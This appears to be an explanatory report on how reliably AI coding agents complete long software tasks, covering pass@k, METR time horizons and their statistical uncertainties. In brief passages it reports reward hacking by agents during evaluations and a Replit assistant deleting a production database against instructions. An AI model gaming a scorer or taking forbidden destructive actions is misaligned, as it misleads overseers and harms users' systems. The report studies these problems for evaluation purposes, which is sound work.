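# How reliably AI agents complete software tasks that take hours, and whether they could do a developer's month of work

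## What separates an agent that can do a task from one that can be relied on to do it?

A coding agent is a language model that takes a software task described in ordinary language and works on it over many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code until it has a result to hand back. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. By late 2026 such agents sometimes finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or much longer. But an agent that finishes a task once may fail at it the next time, so its best result is a poor guide to how much of a developer's work it could take over.

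### How a run proceeds

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (or "harness"), gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The scaffold sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a closing message with no tool call. By then the main product is usually the code the agent has changed on the user's machine. The user can submit that code to a project, where maintainers accept or reject it.

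A single run can include hundreds of tool calls, and each one adds text to the conversation. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can handle at once. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version in a step called compaction. On a long task, the model therefore works partly from a condensed record of what it did earlier.

An agent's closing message is weak evidence that the work is done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that ends by reporting a booked flight, where success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. For code, the usual check is a set of automated tests. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problem reports in open-source Python projects, counts a solution as successful only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others.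 Anthropic also points out that any such score measures the model and its scaffold together, so the same model may score differently in a different scaffold.

### Human time, running time and size

An "hour-long" task can mean one that takes a skilled person an hour or one that keeps an agent running for an hour. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, mostly measures human time by paying professionals to attempt its tasks and averaging the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when agents complete a task they are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer steps and often write the code in one go. A task that takes a person two hours may therefore take an agent well under an hour.

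The size of what an agent delivers (lines of code, files, features) is another separate matter. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split the problems among themselves. Its typical example of a task lasting many hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. If an agent converts 160 unrelated files to a new format, and each file would take a person an hour, it has done a working month of human labor, but no part of the job is harder than a one-hour task.

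Human time is also less exact than it sounds. METR's professionals come to each task cold, like a new hire or a freelancer, and somebody who already knew the code would usually be quicker. People also differ from one another. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. (A time horizon is the human time at which an agent's predicted success rate equals a stated level, such as 50%.)

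With these quantities apart, three claims that often blur together come apart too:

1. An agent once did a month's work in an hour.
2. An agent reliably does tasks that take a person an hour.
3. An agent reliably does tasks that take a person a month.

In the claim about a single feat, the hour is the agent's running time, while in the claim about reliable one-hour work, it is the time a person would take, so neither claim implies the other. One genuine success is enough to establish the feat, provided that the month is also measured by how long a person would take and not just by the volume of code. Establishing reliability takes repeated attempts at many tasks of the stated length.

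It is also hard to define what the task is when the work takes a month. METR (2026) notes that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most human tasks lasting months require collaboration. It leaves open whether an AI with a time horizon of three years could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job independently. The same ambiguity arises for a month of work, because a developer asks colleagues questions along the way and uses their answers to do the work.

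### Counting successes over repeated attempts

The figure that people most often quote for an agent is its success rate, the share of single attempts that succeed. Researchers write it pass@1. Repeated attempts at the same task allow two more figures. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

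pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Researchers calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task and then average over the tasks. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for work that calls for reliability. It associates pass@k with discovery, as in programming, where one correct attempt in many may be enough because tests can identify it.

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), for example, covers 507 business tasks with 20 runs of each. The standard estimate considers every group of k runs out of the n. The share of groups with at least one success, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), estimates pass@k. The share with only successes, C(c, k)/C(n, k), estimates pass^k. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Five successes in ten runs give about 92%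 for pass@3 and 8% for pass^3. Many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), so readers can't calculate these estimates for larger k.

A single run can miss differences in how consistently agents solve tasks. Given ten tasks, for example, agent A might always solve the same five and never the other five, while agent B has a 50% chance of solving each one. Both agents would solve five tasks per run on average.

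| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

B has a (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256, chance of failing a given task eight times in a row, and the same chance of succeeding eight times in a row. A gets the same result however many times it repeats the task.

The average success rate alone is therefore not enough to calculate pass^k. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which passes three trials in a row about 42% of the time. That figure is right if the agent succeeds 75% of the time on every task. An agent that always solves the same three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^3 of 75%. Anthropic also says that by ten attempts pass@k nears 100% and pass^k falls to 0%, which fits the first agent but not the second.

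In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that two agents can have the same average accuracy even if one fails on the same tasks every time and the other fails at random. Their consistency measure distinguishes the two by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the agent's chance of completing a task. An agent that always fails the same tasks and always completes the rest scores 1, while an agent that completes each task half the time scores 0.

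Agent A is easier to delegate to. After one pass through the ten tasks, its user knows which five to hand over and which five to keep. With agent B, success on a task on Monday doesn't make success on Tuesday any more likely, so the user has to check every result. In software, though, if a quick check catches every wrong result, the user can rerun agent B until it succeeds. This takes two attempts per task on average and solves tasks that A never will.

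A's advantage also depends on the user recognising which tasks it can solve. Developers rarely fix the same bug twice, so they have to judge a new task by its resemblance to earlier ones. If it does not visibly resemble either the five tasks that A solves or the five that it doesn't, the user has a 50% chance of success with either agent, and the only benefit of A's consistency is knowing that a failed attempt is not worth repeating.

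Real agents fall between the two. METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 (August 2025) always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a sign of solutions that an agent can find but doesn't find consistently. Further training may make those solutions more frequent, though the paper cautions that pass@k neither predicts nor bounds what training will achieve.

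### What a demonstration is evidence of

In January 2026 Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, wrote that Claude Code had generated in an hour what her team had built the year before, a system for coordinating many AI agents. In the same posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she said that the result was "not perfect" and that she had been building a toy version from a three-paragraph description. The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team…* (2026) reported the context she added after the story spread. She wrote that Google had built several versions over the year, with no clear winner, and that coding agents given the best surviving ideas could produce "a decent toy version" in about an hour.

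The hour was the agent's running time, the year was a team's calendar time on a much larger job, and the agent delivered a toy version. Much of the team's year seems to have gone into learning which designs were worth building, while Claude Code built a small version of a system whose main ideas already existed. Nobody measured how long a person would take to do the same work. Claude Code still succeeded, and Dogan said that the quality surprised her and that it made good design recommendations although she had not prompted it in depth about design. But one success doesn't show how many similar attempts fail.

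Selective reporting makes this worse. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 2% of the time and 100 people each try it once, independently. The chance that at least one succeeds (pass@100) is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The person who succeeds is the one likely to post about it, so the public in effect sees pass@k without knowing k.

Mathematicians have discussed unreported AI failures more openly than programmers have, perhaps because the correctness of a proof is easier to settle than the quality of a program. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, writes that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that the number of attempts, the human help and the computing cost often go undisclosed. Earlier that year, in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he described the models' record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The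 Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that in January 2026 a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems, which are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or liked, showed success rates of one to two percent. Individual solutions, meanwhile, drew wide attention.

AI has correctly solved open mathematics problems, some of them famous, but the announced solutions don't show how often it succeeds. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls them "a numerator without a denominator". Measuring a success rate requires fixing the tasks and the budget in advance and publishing every result, which the paper did with 68 open problems. Each AI got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time and no human guidance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four models solved none. These rates are not typical of AI in mathematics,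 because Bloom chose the problems for their difficulty and interest, and the list excluded any that AI had already solved by August 2026.

Even in controlled tests, a score can resemble pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Tao reports that in the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. A user with only one of those systems should expect no more than seven passing answers, and quite possibly fewer.

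A demonstration can easily leave out the human help an agent received, often without any intent to mislead. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, recommends revising a plan with Claude until it is solid. He says Claude can then usually finish the task in one pass. Someone who watches only that pass will think Claude did the planning alone.

### What dependability requires

A dependable agent needs a high success rate on the kind of task it is given, and how high depends on whether anyone reviews the output. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of their research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of its failures stops mattering. They accept lower accuracy from tools whose output a person reviews. The threshold is their judgement, not a measurement, and it is probably too strict for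 code that a team can test and roll back.

At lower success rates, the user must be able to predict or detect the failures. If an agent completes 90 tasks out of 100 and flags the ten it got wrong, a person has ten tasks to redo. If it reports all 100 as finished, someone must review all 100 to find the ten, which can take more time than the agent saved. Consistency helps because failures that recur on the same tasks are easier to predict. What Rabanser and colleagues call robustness also helps, meaning that the agent still performs well when someone rewords the instruction or a tool returns an error.

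A reliable agent must also do limited damage when it fails. A success rate counts a badly formatted file and a deleted database as one failure each. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Instructions alone are evidently not enough, and scaffolds also restrict what the agent's commands can do. Codex runs its shell commands in a sandbox that limits file and network access, and its standing instructions cover when to ask the user for permission. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from other servers have to enforce their own limits.

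## How long a software task can agents complete, and at what success rate?

The most widely cited estimates come from METR, which reports an agent's time horizon, meaning how long a person would take to do the tasks that the agent completes about half the time. METR estimates that the best agents had a time horizon of about an hour in early 2025 and about a working week by November 2026. For an 80% success rate, the tasks have to be several times shorter, and nobody has measured how short they would have to be for 99%.

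### From timed people to a fitted curve

The method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks of very different lengths. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a developer between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Most of the others come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. Seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. One task in the middle of the range, which takes a person about 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a Python script that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster on a graphics processor.

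METR then times professionals on the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours. METR uses an expert's estimate for the tasks that nobody completed or attempted.

METR's staff then choose a scaffold for the agent and fix spurious failures on a small practice set. According to METR, they next run the agent six independent times on every task (the 2025 paper used eight), limiting the time and the amount of text the model can process in each run. An automatic scorer decides whether a run succeeded. For tasks scored on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, an agent has to match the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers also check suspicious runs by hand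 for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scorer without doing the intended task, and correct the scores. The whole evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and takes at least a week or two.

The last step turns these results into a curve. METR assumes that an agent's chance p of completing a task depends on the task's human time t as follows:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time. For each agent, METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^β.

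Solving the same equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, as METR (2026) sets out in a note on its statistical assumptions:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the term in the first bracket is 1/4. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 therefore has an 80% horizon of 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) hours, or about 1 hour 11 minutes. The same curve predicts that the agent will complete about 40% of tasks that take a person 24 hours.

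METR estimates the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times in five, from a curve that is described by only two numbers and fitted to every task in the suite. Tasks far too hard or far too easy to provide much information about 80% success therefore still affect the estimate. As METR acknowledges, an agent that gets better at the hardest tasks, and no worse at anything else, can end up with a lower 80% horizon because the extra successes flatten the curve.

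### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues published the founding paper on AI time horizons in March 2025. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, which was added in a later version of the paper, had one of 110 minutes. Over those six years the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). The 80% horizons grew at nearly the same pace but were four to six times shorter. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the 50% trend and estimated that it would reach one-month tasks, which they count as 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

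Agents soon began to run out of hard tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The change of tasks raised GPT-5's 50% horizon from about 2.3 hours to about 3.6 and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Because older models' horizons fell and newer ones' rose, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

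Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how this upset the forecast she had made in January. Starting from a best model at about five hours, she had expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 accounted for a large part of that increase in the first two months of the year.

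In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the existing task suite. An agent's horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to half, and the suite had hardly any tasks long enough to locate that point. It had none longer than 30 hours and few near that length. As of August, the page listed no horizons for several later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

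Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks far longer than those in the old suite, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgment, on which models did worse, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

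That pace is a tenfold increase per year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time in the 2025 paper. Faisal does not give the success rate for the working-week figure, but it is almost certainly 50%, the level METR has always used for its headline results. He does mention that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. That is understandable, since timing several professionals on tasks of a week or more would be expensive, but it makes the new figure less certain than the ones for 2025.

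### How much shorter the 80% horizon is

For delegating work, an 80% success rate is closer to usable than 50%, but still not very close. The table compares the 50% and 80% horizons. The values for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's from the release of GPT-5, as copied in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Those for Opus 4.6 come from METR's note of March 2026, and the one for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal, with a working week taken as 40 hours.

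| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | Original | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Original | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 1.1 | about 12 h | slightly over 1 h | about 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | November 2026 | about 40 h | – | – |

The gap appears to have doubled, but there are good reasons, most of them from METR, to doubt that agents' reliability has lagged behind their ability to complete much longer tasks occasionally.

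Agents occasionally fail at very easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so even a few of these failures have a large influence on the fit. They flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR measured this effect by editing the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded in every run on tasks under 15 minutes. Although the edit could only improve the agent's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The ratio between them fell from about ten to a little over four.

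An error in METR's own procedure had skewed the results in the same direction. Until 3 March 2026, METR penalized large values of β when fitting the curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. (The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction.) METR then tried about a dozen alternatives to its standard curve. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

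The alternative that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit uses the same slope, β, for all models. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is 4^(1/β), so a shared β makes the ratio the same for every model by construction. The evidence for a growing gap therefore depends on fitting a separate slope to each model, and these slopes appear too noisy to be worth estimating. The ratio may not be constant, but the table is only weak evidence that it has grown.

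If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is still about five times its 80% horizon, a 50% horizon of a working week corresponds to an 80% horizon of about one working day. If the ratio is ten, the 80% horizon is about half a working day.

### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

An agent that works without supervision would need a success rate much higher than 80%, so the 99% horizon would be useful to know. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds if β is 0.6. If β is 0.86, which corresponds to the fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in the founding paper, it gives about three and a half minutes. The result therefore changes tenfold with β, which METR can estimate only very imprecisely, and both figures depend on the extreme end of the curve, where the fit is known to be poor.

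Measuring the 99% horizon directly is also hard because it would take many more tasks. METR points out that these would have to be very short, which makes them difficult to design and to time people on. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time fails on average once in 100 runs, so a researcher needs several hundred runs to tell it apart from one that succeeds 97% of the time. Running a few tasks many times does not solve this, because an agent tends to get the same result each time it repeats a task.

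Faulty tasks also make a 99% horizon hard to measure. If one task in 50 had a scorer that rejected correct solutions, a flawless agent would score 98% and have no 99% horizon at any length. The same fault would hardly affect the 50% horizon. When METR revised its suite for *Time Horizon 1.1*, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack.

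People also fail at trivial tasks, between one time in 200 and one in 100, according to research METR cites. If an agent's rate of careless errors is slightly above one in 100, it can't succeed 99% of the time on even the shortest tasks.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%. That is a reasonable guess, but Kwa and colleagues did not think their data were good enough to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

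### How exact the numbers are

METR gives each horizon a 95% interval. To compute it, the researchers thousands of times draw a new random sample of task families, then of tasks within them, then of runs, and fit the curve again. Cotra reports that the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 hours to 66 hours, or from less than one working day to more than eight. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. There are few long tasks, many of their human times are guesses, and the model completes so many of them that the rest give little evidence of where its ability ends.

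More runs on the same tasks would not narrow this interval much. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured how often all of a model's runs on a task had the same result. If the runs were independent and succeeded at the rates the standard curve predicts, about 60% of these sets would have matching results. In METR's data, 83% do. One run therefore gives most of the information you would get from the other five, so narrowing the interval substantially would require more tasks.

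A handful of tasks can greatly change a model's 50% horizon, as METR found when it excluded those whose descriptions and solutions are public, about 15% of the suite. For most models, the horizon changed by 5 to 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, which contributes only five tasks to the suite. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Opus 4.6 may have seen the answers in training, although Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR also notes that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation problems like this one.

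The software around the model also has some effect on its measured time horizon. While preparing *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR moved its evaluations to a different platform and tested five models on the old tasks on both platforms. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose by about a third, from 122 minutes to 164, while GPT-4o's fell by about a third, from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. All the changes were well within the intervals, and only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse on the new platform.

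The human times are also uncertain, but METR's intervals treat them as exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, people had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The tasks assigned the longest times are disproportionately those whose times are too high, so an agent that completes them gets too much credit. METR tried to estimate the effect of these errors by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that the 50% horizons of the best models are about 30% too high and the 80% horizons about 20% too low, but METR could not rule out an effect of zero, or one about twice as large.

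ErnestScribbler, whose check of the human times gave the factor of 2.3 mentioned earlier, also found a bias in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, although about half of the attempts at its longer tasks failed, so its times understate how hard those tasks are. Taking the failures into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. This roughly offsets the other correction, which lowers the horizons of the best models by perhaps a third. A horizon of 12 hours is best understood as roughly one or two working days.

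### Why the trend is firmer than the numbers

An error that affects all models alike changes every horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the doubling time. This is why ErnestScribbler could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's horizons are 2.3 times too long and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, agents would reach any given task length only a little over four months later than the chart suggests.

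ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. This would make long tasks appear shorter than they are relative to short ones and could change the doubling time, but the public data are not enough to tell whether it happened. When METR changed its task suite, the doubling time for models since 2023 shortened by about a fifth, more than in any of ErnestScribbler's variations.

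The formula for METR's curve treats every doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models had completed it, using item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students at the same time. They then related difficulty to human time with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data.

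The spline is almost flat between roughly two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Elsewhere it is close to METR's straight line. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The new estimates predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard method on all 12 scores that Nguyen and Fithian used.

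Most of the improvement concerns models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, a group that includes GPT-4 and that the best agents surpassed long ago. For judging agents in late 2026, the finding matters mainly as a warning, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks between 30 hours and a month long. If difficulty levels off again in that range, horizons could shoot up with little real progress, and if it rises steeply, they could stall while models continue to improve. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially so far. They also found that a direct estimate of each model's ability, made without reference to human time, rises almost exactly as METR's chart does.

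If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 40 hours to 160 hours, a working month, in a little over seven months. The trend has run well ahead of the founding paper's forecast range, which began in mid-2028. But *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the *Time Horizon 1.1* data, fitted four plausible trend curves and found that they describe the past about equally well but disagree strongly about the future. The predicted date for reaching a working month therefore depends mostly on which curve the forecaster chooses. METR had reported in 2025 that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity, but that comparison covered only models up to March 2025 and did not rule out other shapes.

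### How close the tasks are to real work

All of these analyses take METR's tasks as given. A more basic criticism is that the tasks are unlike developers' work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR agrees that its chart does not support that conclusion. Its tasks are well specified and a program can score them, whereas no program can grade the results of most jobs. METR adds that agents do substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole.

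Kwa and colleagues had tried to measure how much this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task is novel, resources are limited or the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar pace on more and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau. The researchers also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from open-source projects, and found an even faster trend, with a doubling time of about 70 days. METR later found similar exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting points.

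Transformer's critic replied that the other fields are not independent confirmation, because many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of these benchmarks. If every measurement has the same faults, agreement between them shows little. This criticism is fair and also applies to SWE-bench Verified. The comparison by messiness is harder to dismiss, since it tests for a slowdown where the critics would expect one. But even METR's messier tasks are tidy compared with a real project, and Kwa and colleagues do not rule out slower progress on the full range of a software engineer's work.

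Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty outside METR's suite. Nguyen and Fithian cite two attempts to apply the method to other work. METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding video, and other researchers found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even a carefully calculated time horizon means little where the relation is weak.

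METR's defence, then, mostly concerns how fast agents are improving. It concedes much of the criticism about the level they have reached. So far, data from real work suggest that agents perform far below the level estimated on METR's scale. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on that scale with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of agents. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam did not have METR measurements for these models and inferred their horizons from a general index of AI capability.

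Part of any such difference comes from whose time is measured. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. The agents' success rates were about what the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If that ratio also held for long tasks, which nobody has tested, a 40-hour horizon would correspond to between two and eight hours of work for a developer who already knows the project.

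## Why does the success rate fall as tasks get longer?

The simplest explanation is that a longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a model based on this idea, with one parameter for each agent, roughly reproduces the decline in METR's data. He has since given up part of the model, but competing models are easiest to understand as corrections to it.

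### A half-life for each agent

Ord's model comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. Its main quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord assumes that an agent's hazard rate is the same for every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. The success rate then falls in the way a radioactive sample decays:

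success rate at length t = 2^(−t/T50)

T50, the 50% horizon, is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. It acts as a half-life here, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Setting the formula equal to a success rate p and taking logarithms gives the horizon at that rate:

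horizon at p = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is therefore about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (0.223/0.693). The 90% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 0.0145 times, or 1/69 of it.

The model assumes that an hour-long task is as risky as six ten-minute tasks in a row, or any other set of parts that add up to an hour, so the steps don't have to be equal. It also assumes that every part must succeed, so it doesn't allow for an agent making a mistake and repairing it later.

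When Ord wrote, the best agent in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.25, fairly close to the predicted 0.32. Ord also drew his curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curve, though it has one adjustable number instead of two. He did not test the fit formally, and he called the results suggestive.

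The model fits people much less well. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard rate would then predict a success rate of 2^(−8), or 0.4%, on 12-hour tasks, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate, instead of squaring it, each time the length doubles.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different abilities.

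### What the choice of curve does at 99%

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon. On METR's logistic curve, that gap corresponds to a steepness, β, of about 0.86. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, so the 99% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 99^(1/β), or about 207. Under a constant hazard rate, it would be the 50% horizon divided by about 69.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of one working month, its 99% horizon is about 46 minutes under the logistic curve and about 2.3 hours under the constant hazard rate. The 50% horizon alone isn't enough to determine which is right.

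A third curve soon joined them. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which survival analysts use when the hazard rate changes over time:

success rate at length t = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises as the task goes on. If k is below 1, it falls, so an agent that has got through the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next hour. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Newer AI models had lower hazard rates overall, but their k was not consistently lower.

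Ord dropped the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because of the agreement across models. For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on tasks longer than the horizon and less on shorter ones. If an agent with a k of 0.6 and a person with a k of 0.37 both had a 50% horizon of one hour, the formula would predict success rates on eight-hour tasks of 9% for the agent and 22% for the person. On one-minute tasks, it would predict 94% for the agent and 86% for the person. The 86% looks too low for a skilled professional, and may be a sign that the curve describes a mixed group of people better than it describes any one of them.

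The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 160 hours. The logistic and Weibull curves both use an assumed 80% horizon of 32 hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at four times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 52 h | 24 h | 2.3 h | 6% |
| Logistic (β = 0.86) | 32 h | 12 h | 46 min | 23% |
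| Weibull (k = 0.70) | 32 h | 11 h | 24 min | 16% |

The logistic and Weibull curves are almost the same down to the 90% horizon but differ by a factor of two at 99%. Hamilton found that each fitted better for seven models, so the data give little reason to prefer either. His own curves, which he didn't force to agree at 80%, lie further apart, and by Ord's account the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he found it more plausible before looking at the data, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Any estimate of what an agent can do 99% of the time depends largely on the choice of curve, unless it comes from counting failures.

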